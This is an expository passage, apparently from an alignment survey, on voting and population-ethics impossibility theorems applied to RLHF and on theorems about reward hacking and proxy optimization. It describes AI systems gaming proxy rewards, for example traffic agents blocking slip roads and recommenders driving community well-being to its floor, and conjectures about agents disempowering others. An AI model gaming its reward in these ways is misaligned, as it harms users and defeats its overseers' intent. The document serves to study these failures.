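An axiom's strength is not in itself a reason to reject it. Only 46,656 of the 10²⁸ rules treat alternatives equally, but most people would want an election to treat them equally. Almost all of the 10²⁸ rules are haphazard tables of rankings that nobody would propose, so excluding them does no harm. The moral objection to independence is that it also excludes rules people have good reasons to want, such as Borda's method, and counting the excluded rules doesn't measure that loss.

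Which of two requirements is stronger can also depend on something morally unimportant, such as the number of candidates. Endriss and Schmidtlein compare the requirement to treat all candidates equally with the requirement to elect any candidate who beats every other one head to head. With an odd number of voters, the second requirement is stronger when there are three candidates, but the first is stronger when there are four. It would be odd to change one's mind about which requirement is more reasonable because a fourth candidate had entered.

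### What lies outside the class

A proof about every rule covers only what its definition counts as a rule. Tang and Lin's proof concerns rankings without ties, so it needs a further argument to cover ties, whereas the proof with decisive groups allows them from the start. Neither proof covers ballots with grades, because a list of grades is not one of the profiles in the table. They don't cover lotteries either, because a lottery is not one of the possible entries. The table also can't show that one of the two people is starving, because it contains only rankings.

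Extending the class of procedures a theorem covers may or may not preserve the impossibility. When Gibbard extended the theorem on strategic voting to procedures of any form, a dictator was still required. Allowing chance made random dictatorships possible, and allowing payments made Groves mechanisms possible, in which honesty is a dominant strategy without a dictator. Checking the original proof more carefully would not have revealed these results, because the proof is valid whether or not its class includes every procedure worth considering.

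## Impossibility theorems from voting and ethics applied to AI

The voting theorems are relevant to AI whenever a developer turns many people's judgments into one objective. Chatbot developers routinely do this through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer fits a reward function to their choices, then trains the chatbot to give responses that score highly.

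### Reward learning as vote counting

Developers usually fit the rewards with the *Bradley–Terry model*. If two responses y and z have rewards r(y) and r(z), the model predicts that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

An annotator is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal rewards, and has about a 73% chance of preferring a response whose reward is higher by 1. The developer chooses the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. This makes sense if the annotators are all trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. If they disagree about what a good response is, fitting the rewards combines their conflicting views, and in the simplest case it does this by Borda's method, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

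Suppose the developer knows, for every pair of responses, the share P(y, z) of annotators who prefer y to z, and can give each response whatever reward fits best. The best rewards minimize

−Σ P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero, which means that

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z),

with both sums taken over all the other responses z. The right side is y's Borda score divided by the number of annotators, apart from a constant. If we add 1/2 to both sides for a comparison of y with itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. So a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward.

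The fitted model reproduces each response's total wins, but not necessarily its result against any particular rival. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. A majority puts blue first, but Borda's method gives red 12 points, blue 11 and green 7. The Bradley–Terry rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. A chatbot trained hard enough on these rewards would always answer "red".

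Many developers first replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows *Copeland's rule*. This rule ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes, so it ranks Blue first.

### What Arrow's theorem implies for reward learning

Borda's method meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence, which is the hardest to justify. So Arrow's theorem doesn't show that developers cannot combine annotators' judgments.

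Giving up independence lets a developer promote an answer by adding paraphrases of it to the comparisons. Green comes immediately below red in all five rankings, as a slightly clumsier paraphrase of red would, and without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. A developer may easily add such paraphrases by accident, because language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide which responses count as close.

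Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, made an early attempt to apply the theorems of Arrow and Sen to RLHF, and concluded that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Arrow proved that no voting rule meets his conditions, but Mishra takes the theorem to mean that there is no *unique* voting rule for training AI democratically.

Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem doesn't work either. Two annotators judge three statements about a political party. One ranks them "it's complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "it's complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets the second annotator settle both comparisons that involve "it's complicated". This produces the second annotator's own ranking, which contains no cycle and respects the one preference the two share. Sen's theorem is still true, but like Arrow's it shows only that some possible combinations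 of preferences create a conflict, not that every chatbot must fail every user. Mishra's practical proposal, that developers should disclose how they combine annotators' judgments, is good and doesn't depend on the theorems.

Choosing at random offers a way around Arrow's conditions. A *maximal lottery* picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average in pairwise votes. It always picks blue in the example above, and gives each alternative a one-third chance in Condorcet's cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training chatbots to imitate maximal lotteries. They cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt that no other method satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to random choice.

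Sen avoided Arrow's impossibility by allowing comparisons of people's welfare, but these are harder to use here. If 60% of annotators choose one response, the data don't show how much the other 40% mind. Halpern and colleagues report that even with two responses, such data generally cannot identify the one with the higher total welfare.

### Preferences that everyone shares

A real reward function also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it can't give each one a separate reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward functions that are weighted sums of a response's known features. It finds that fitting such a function can reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

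In a version of their example with slightly different numbers, two-thirds of the annotators value both features equally, and the rest dislike the first and don't care about the second.

| Response | Features | Value to two-thirds | Value to one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The two groups rank the responses in opposite orders. One-third of annotators prefer b to a and two-thirds prefer b to c, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts b halfway between a and c. If the features have weights w₁ and w₂, a leads b by w₁ and b leads c by w₁ + w₂. These leads are equal only if w₂ is zero.

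Suppose we add a close copy of each response, so that the balance among the three stays almost the same. The copies of a and b have slightly less of the first feature. The copy of c has features (−ε, 2ε), where ε is tiny. Every annotator prefers this copy to c by ε, but the fit still gives nearly all the weight to the first feature, so the copy gets a lower reward than c.

Ge and colleagues prove that the same kind of failure can occur with almost any convex measure of error, not just Bradley–Terry's. These methods can also fail to return the majority's ranking when a weighted sum could produce it. But these results are not an impossibility theorem of Arrow's kind, because the same paper gives a rule that avoids both failures. The rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the response with the best Copeland score among those that a weighted sum could put there without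 overriding a unanimous preference. The failures therefore come from choosing rewards by minimizing total error, not from using weighted sums.

More flexible reward functions don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network of any fixed width. For polynomials, the proof constructs a set of responses where unanimity fails after the degree is fixed, using 112 responses for degree 10. A more flexible function might satisfy unanimity on those same 112 responses.

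Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the voters. This makes unanimity a more useful requirement, since three principles will often agree about a pair of responses when a thousand people would not. They then look for a remedy in the data, and find that a weighted sum fitted in the usual way respects unanimous preferences if the responses in each pair differ by the same amount and the differences point in all directions equally often. This result needs some further assumptions, and the sum may still go against the majority. Real training data won't be this uniform, but a developer has some control over which comparisons to collect.

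### Annotators who misreport

Annotators might also answer dishonestly to steer the chatbot towards their own views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if, whatever data the others supply, no annotator can expect to get a chatbot they like better by answering as if they had different preferences. A looser version allows a small gain.

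*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies a family of strategyproof methods. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the AI system will face a known range of questions, each a choice between two responses. People vote on each question separately. The voting rule may differ between questions, provided that a vote for a response never makes that response less likely. No one gains by voting dishonestly, because a vote on one question affects only that question, and a person's total benefit is the sum of their benefits from each question.

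A random dictatorship, which gives the answer a randomly drawn person would give, belongs to this family. Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance applies when people can have any preferences over the results, and it leaves few other rules once results that everyone likes less than another are excluded. Restricting utilities to weighted sums allows fewer preferences, so more rules remain, including a majority vote on each question.

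Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with randomly varying answers can give everyone the same expected benefit as a random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as we like, so the developer doesn't have to draw a person each time.

Random dictatorship can still be a poor choice. If nine people slightly prefer an answer that badly harms a tenth person, random dictatorship picks that answer nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, depending on people's preferences, the method can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. When they applied it to real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was moderate, but some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would have done better with answers picked by coin toss.

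The same paper shows that ordinary reward learning comes close to a strategyproof method if the system answers with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry fit predicts. Each person's expected benefit is then the same as if a random annotator had answered each question. But developers then train the chatbot to seek high rewards. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if nothing restrains this training, the chatbot always gives the more popular of two responses, however small its lead.

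Kim and colleagues also prove that with more than two possible responses, pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to carry out a random dictatorship. Suppose half the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if half ranked B, A, C and half ranked C, A, B. The pooled data are identical, even though nobody puts B first in the first case and half do in the second. The positive results of Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on questions with two possible answers, whereas a chatbot has an enormous number of possible replies.

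All of these results take people's preferences as given and concern how to combine them. If there were only one annotator, copying that person's ranking would meet all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators, which serves no purpose when only one person's preferences count. The voting theorems therefore can't settle whether a developer could specify what one person values.

### Ranking populations

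Some impossibility theorems in ethics do apply to a single person's values. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that they matter for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as one that allocates doctors' time. The theorems come from *population ethics*, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of them. One uses four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal:

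- *Quality*: there is a population, all with the same very high welfare, that is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- *Dominance addition*: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.
- *Inequality aversion*: take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any group at the high level. If enough people are at the low level, it is at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middle level instead.
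- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas derives the contradiction in three steps. Suppose the excellent population described by the quality condition is a million people with welfare 100, and a life with welfare 3 is barely worth living.

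| Population | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| 1 million at 100 | |
| 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | Not worse, by dominance addition |
| 100 million at 2 | At least as good, by inequality aversion |
| 100 million at 3 | Better, by egalitarian dominance |

(Inequality aversion doesn't specify how many people are needed. If only total welfare counts, 99 million are enough, and otherwise it may take more.) By the quality condition, the first population is at least as good as the last. The last is better than the third, which is at least as good as the second. So the first is better than the second, which contradicts dominance addition.

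Any three of the conditions are compatible. Ranking populations by total welfare violates only quality. It leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Ranking by average welfare violates only dominance addition. Ranking by the welfare of the best-off person violates only inequality aversion, and treating all populations as equally good violates only egalitarian dominance.

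Someone who wants to reject a condition might start with inequality aversion. Thomas observes that this condition is more plausible if small steps, each worth about as much as a gram of chocolate, connect the high level of welfare with the low one. If instead some goods are of a different order from others, it may be that no number of small gains makes up for losing them. Other philosophers reject the quality condition and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In response, Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, weakens that condition, so that rejecting it means accepting a conclusion that is harder to accept, in which the better population also contains any number of people whose lives are very bad.

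Eckersley suggests that Arrow's theorem may not trouble AI designers, because it relies on our being unable to compare people's welfare and on a need to give people good incentives. Incentives play no part in Arrow's theorem. It does rely on our being unable to compare welfare, but Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, notes that making such comparisons exposes us to the impossibility theorems about populations.

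### Leaving some comparisons open

To avoid the impossibility, Eckersley proposes giving machines uncertain objectives. One version uses a *partial order*, which may leave two outcomes unranked. In the example, a system could leave open how the first population compares with the second and with the last. It would then violate none of the conditions outright, but it would not fully satisfy them. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in such a cycle must stay open. If only one were open, the other comparisons would settle it by transitivity.

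The other version assigns a probability to each comparison. If a cycle has n steps, any complete ranking violates at least one of the n conditions. The probabilities of violation therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With the four conditions above, the system must assign at least one condition a 25% or greater probability of being violated.

A partial order still fails at least one condition as written, because the contradiction above never assumed that every two populations are comparable. Arrhenius's theorem of 1999, which uses five different conditions, doesn't assume this either. Eckersley avoids the contradiction only by also relaxing the conditions, so that "at least as good" becomes "not worse". That change may be reasonable, but it needs its own argument.

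It is also unclear what a system should do when its objective doesn't rank the options. Eckersley considers doing nothing, choosing at random and asking a person, among other possibilities, and calls none of them ideal. The same theorem applies to the person who answers. Eckersley also points out that learning the objective from people's choices doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking.

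The theorems show that no ranking of populations fits all the listed intuitions, but not that every objective is dangerous. A system that translates letters never has to compare a million excellent lives with a hundred million poor ones, so its objective need not rank populations. Eckersley replies that hospitals and government agencies already face the same tensions in small decisions. That is a good reason to be careful with AI systems that make such decisions, but violating one of the listed intuitions in a rare case is far less serious than a catastrophe.

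Eckersley connects certainty with danger only in two conjectures, and offers no proof of either. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disempower others in almost all cases. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. One difficulty with the second is that an agent that is 70% sure of one objective and 30% sure of another can put both on a common scale and maximize their weighted average. That average gives a complete ranking, so the agent may behave exactly like one that is certain of its objective.

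## Theorems about optimizing an imperfect reward function

Eckersley did not prove that a fixed objective leads to danger, but other researchers have proved theorems about optimizing a proxy instead of the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show when improving the proxy can make the true reward worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show when optimizing a proxy can lower the true reward without limit.

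### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value under a reward function is the average total reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less.

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the values of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

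J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A true reward function and a proxy are *unhackable* on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. One function may still assign two policies equal value when the other doesn't.

In their main example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, written [1, 1, 1]. One proxy, [1, 1, 0], leaves out the kitchen, and another, [1, 0, 0], leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen.

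| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. If one policy scores higher on it than another, that policy earns at least 1 more from the attic and bedroom and at most 1 less from the kitchen, so its true reward can't be lower. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but earns less true reward.

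Ignoring differences between rooms can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how much each room is worth. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, scores higher than cleaning the kitchen.

### Policies that use chance

The table assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable too. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher on the proxy than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten (1 versus 0.9), but its true reward is lower (1 versus 1.9).

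This happens with nearly every proxy. A reward function is *trivial* on a set of policies if it gives them all the same value. A set of policies is *open* if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy that differs only slightly in its probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment of the kind they consider, **if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on it rank its policies in the same order.** This applies to the set of all policies, because the policies that give every action some chance form an open set.

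The reason is geometric. The robot's policy is a point in a cube, with its probabilities of cleaning each of the three rooms as coordinates. The eight policies in the table are the corners. A reward function's three numbers give the direction of an arrow, and a policy's value rises as its point moves along that arrow. If the arrows for the true reward and the proxy point in different directions, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. From the middle of the cube, for example, we can lower the attic's probability by 0.1 and raise the kitchen's by 0.2. The true reward then rises by 0.1 and the proxy [1, 1, 0] falls by 0.1.

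To find such a step in general, we scale both arrows to length 1 and call them u₁ and u₂, with an angle θ between them. A step of u₁ − u₂ changes the first value by 1 − cos θ and the second by cos θ − 1. The first rises and the second falls unless θ is zero, in which case both reward functions rank all policies the same way. We can make the step short enough to fit inside any open set.

In other environments, *visit counts* replace the three probabilities. They record how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of each visit count times the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the visit counts, and the argument with arrows still works. Skalse and colleagues show that within an open set of policies, the visit counts can move in every direction the environment allows. Because value is linear, reward functions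 that agree throughout one small region must agree everywhere.

Ignoring policies that no competent system would adopt doesn't help, because the policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best possible also contain an open set. So do the policies that choose one particular action at least 99% of the time in each state.

### Finite sets of policies

The argument fails if only finitely many policies are possible, since a small step from one policy may not lead to another. When the robot can't act at random, a designer has a good deal of freedom in setting the weights. If the attic and bedroom have their correct weights of 1, the kitchen's weight can be anything from 0 to 2. With a weight below 0, cleaning the attic alone would score higher than cleaning the attic and kitchen, and with a weight above 2, cleaning the kitchen alone would score higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

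Skalse and colleagues state that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which have different visit counts, and any true reward function, there is a second, non-trivial reward function that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with respect to the first. One can find it by gradually rotating the true reward function, treated as a vector, until it points the opposite way. Two policies must tie before their order reverses, so at the first new tie the ranking has changed but no pair of policies has reversed.

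*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this statement. If there are only two policies, any reward function that doesn't treat them as equal ranks them either as the true reward does or in reverse, so no suitable partner exists. The same happens whenever all the visit counts lie on one line, because the first tie then makes all policies equal. The original proof works when the visit counts don't lie on one line.

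A digital computer can represent only finitely many probabilities, so every real system has a finite set of policies. But these policies lie so close together that a proxy would still need almost the same direction as the true reward to avoid every reversal.

### Inaccurate models of the world

A system with the right reward function can still go wrong if it plans with a *world model*, a set of predictions about what its actions will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model *exploitable* if it ranks one policy above another that would actually earn more reward. The paper proves that if the set of policies contains an open set, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or treats them all as equal.

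The proof with arrows doesn't work here, because a policy's value is not linear in the predicted probabilities. The paper instead compares how the true value and the predicted value change as the policy changes. If the two values rise fastest in different directions at some policy, a small change there can raise one and lower the other. If they rise fastest in the same direction throughout an open set, they must rank all policies alike. This follows because each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so the two can't rank policies alike in one region and differently elsewhere.

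A finite set of policies no longer guarantees that an interesting unexploitable model exists. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns the reward at every step, another never earns it, and the third earns it in only one of two states. Every world model ranks these three the same way, so no unexploitable model can differ from the truth in how it ranks them. This is more a gap in the theory than a danger, because no error in the model can mislead anyone about which of these policies is better.

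The same paper gives a useful positive result by ignoring small reversals. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the world model is never wrong by more than δ about the probability of any event at the next step. If a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, the system's effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. The paper proves that the model and the truth cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each if this horizon is at most

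½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If we tolerate disagreements of up to 1 and the model's error is at most 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Planning 101 steps ahead with the same tolerance would require an error of at most 0.0001. So planning about ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

### Would a designer insist on an unhackable proxy?

The theorem about hackable pairs applies to every finite environment and every pair of reward functions, whether the designer writes the proxy by hand or learns it from data. It also holds regardless of how the system searches for better policies.

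The theorem is a characterization rather than an impossibility theorem, because some proxies meet its condition. Any function that ranks policies in the same order as the true reward function is unhackable with respect to it, including the true reward function itself. To conclude that a designer must fail, we also have to assume that nobody can write down a function that ranks every policy correctly. That is very plausible for something like human welfare, but the theorem neither assumes nor proves it.

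The result depends mostly on the strict definition of "unhackable", which a proxy fails if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference. Suppose the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than c in one step, and the effective planning horizon is h steps. The proxy's value for any policy is then off by at most ch, so the policy with the highest proxy value loses at most 2ch in true reward compared with the best policy. A hackable proxy may therefore be almost harmless if c is tiny.

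The definition also counts reversals that a system would never encounter. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would have a low proxy reward and an enormous true reward. This makes the proxy hackable, but the robot was never going to discover that policy, so the designer has lost nothing. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

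*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) goes further and calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive". It starts from a *base policy*, such as the way people already drive, and requires only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated in the situations that policy leads to. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy does. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. The optimized cars blocked the slip roads, which kept the motorway moving quickly while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

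This definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and let D measure how far the new policy's visit counts depart from the base policy's (their *chi-squared divergence*). Measuring gains in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)D)) / r,

provided the new policy doesn't do anything that the base policy never does. With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25.

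They also tested the idea in five settings, including traffic control, insulin doses for diabetics and chatbot training. In all five, optimizing the proxy alone gave a lower true reward than the base policy, so every proxy was also hackable in the strict sense. Adding a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy raised the true reward above the base policy's in every setting. Insisting on an unhackable proxy would have ruled out these improvements.

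It seems reasonable, then, to reject unhackability as a requirement while still worrying about large losses, because one bad comparison between policies need not be catastrophic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix them. Their theorem, which concerns how much information a safe reward function must carry, counts a result as catastrophic only if the true reward falls below a threshold.

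### Leaving out something that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the size of the loss directly. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, each measuring an attribute that the designer values. The designer's utility U(s) rises with every attribute, but the proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L.

Resources are scarce, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute has a lower bound. A robot starts from some possible state and keeps changing the world until the proxy is arbitrarily close to its highest possible value.

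Their example is a content recommendation system. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these four values can sum to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

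Suppose that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the designer benefits, because revenue and engagement are so low that a small loss of diversity and well-being allows a large gain in revenue and engagement. Midway, utility reaches its highest possible value. After that, the proxy continues to rise but utility falls, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start.

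Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

### When the loss has no limit

An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster. The main theorem gives the condition under which it can be arbitrarily bad: **for every utility level u, the states that would be possible without the floors and have utility of at least u form a compact set.** *Compact* here means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. So changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

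If this condition holds, then for any proxy that leaves out an attribute, and any utility level u, the robot eventually pushes utility down to u or below, provided that attribute's floor is low enough. If the condition fails, this is false for at least one such proxy, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

The proof of sufficiency starts with the possible states whose utility is at least u. They form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, if the floor is low enough, the robot can lower the missing attribute slightly and use the resources this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least u. So once the robot gets close enough to the proxy's maximum, utility must be below u.

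Scarcity alone is not enough, as an example with two attributes shows. Suppose utility is s₁ + s₂, the resources allow any state in which s₁ + s₂ is at most 10, and the proxy is s₁. A robot can keep raising s₁ forever while lowering s₂ by the same amount, and utility stays at 10. The states with high utility form an unbounded strip, so the theorem's condition fails.

Now suppose the possible states are those in which e^s₁ + e^s₂ is at most 10. If s₂ is 0, s₁ can be about 2.2. If s₂ falls to −100, s₁ can rise only to about 2.3. The robot makes this trade because its proxy gives s₂ no weight, and utility drops from about 2 to about −98. With a lower floor on s₂, utility would drop further. The loss is unlimited because each further gain in the proxy requires an ever larger sacrifice, as either the resources needed for it grow or additional gains become less valuable.

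Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an instance of their theorem, but the loss in this example is limited. The sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The robot therefore stops at a utility of 14.1. For a designer who started with a diversity of 10 and nothing else, utility would even rise, from 10 to 14.1.

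### Updating the proxy

The designer in the recommender example could avoid the loss by stopping the robot midway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalize this by letting the designer replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals.

An attribute's *sensitivity* is the utility gained by devoting slightly more resources to it, per unit of resources. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being each have about 0.07, so moving resources from the second pair to the first raises utility. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designer should switch the robot off.

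More generally, the designer puts the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy and revises the list as the world changes. Every step then raises utility until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied in sensitivity. This holds if utility and resource use change smoothly, and if each further gain in an attribute adds no more utility than the last and takes no fewer resources. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up.

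The guarantee can stop holding before the robot reaches the best state. If three attributes are at 4 and the last is at 7.2, utility is 19.2, below the maximum of 20. But those three attributes are tied as the most sensitive, so a proxy that includes two of them might lead the robot to take resources from the third instead of the last.

The result also assumes that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never sacrifices more than its gain requires. A wasteful robot might destroy most of the community's well-being for a negligible rise in revenue before the designer could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if we can't rule this out, the plan with the best worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

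Another remedy is to make the robot hold every attribute outside the proxy constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. If the proxy is also updated repeatedly, each time using the most and least sensitive attributes, the process leads to the best possible state. But this remedy requires the robot to protect attributes that its proxy omits, which is much of the original problem.

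To pick the most sensitive attributes for each update, the designer must also know how much all L of them matter at each moment, including those too hard to put in the proxy. Updating further requires the robot to let the designer change its objective, which the model assumes.

### How much the incomplete proxy explains

This theorem comes closer to a result about danger than the one on hackable pairs does, because it establishes how bad the outcome can get. It holds for every choice of attributes to leave out and every way of optimizing the proxy, provided the proxy rises continuously with each attribute it includes. But it doesn't show that a designer has to leave anything out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this because they consider it impractical to list everything people value.

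Most designers would probably accept the premise for a system with wide powers. They have more reason to question the model's assumption that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others. A platform that makes its users miserable may lose them and the revenue they bring, in which case a proxy that includes only revenue gives some protection to well-being. The model excludes such connections. They may be common, although few people would want to rely on them to protect everything they value.

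A designer can also avoid the theorem by capping the proxy. Suppose the recommender gets no credit for revenue or engagement above 5. From the starting state in the table, an efficient robot would raise both to 5 and then stop. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a proxy that always increases with the attributes it includes. The designer still has to know where to set the cap, and a wasteful robot could do damage before reaching it. But the unlimited loss depends as much on the proxy always rewarding more of the attributes it includes as on its omitting others.

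The remaining condition, a very low floor, is hard to assess without a particular case. Content diversity can't fall below a single item shown to everyone, but harm to a community might have no obvious limit. If the floor is not low enough, the theorem still implies that a robot that converges to a stable state will drive whatever the proxy omits down to its floor, but the designer may lose little as a result.

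Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a weaker result that needs no such floor. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect the tasks their employer can't measure. In their version, an AI system divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and its developers evaluate only some of them. The system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the true objective. They show that the system's division of effort is always worse than the best possible one.

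The shortfall may be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the system gives the unevaluated quality half as much weight as the evaluated one. The system then spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated quality and loses about 5% of the best possible total.

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows without bound as AI systems get more tools and developers can evaluate a smaller share of what matters, but their model doesn't guarantee this. When only one of 100 qualities is evaluated, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.5%, because the system still divides its effort correctly among the other 99.

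## How much information a safe reward function must carry

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that the designer leaves something out of the proxy. A more general theorem would show how much a designer must include before the proxy is safe to optimize.

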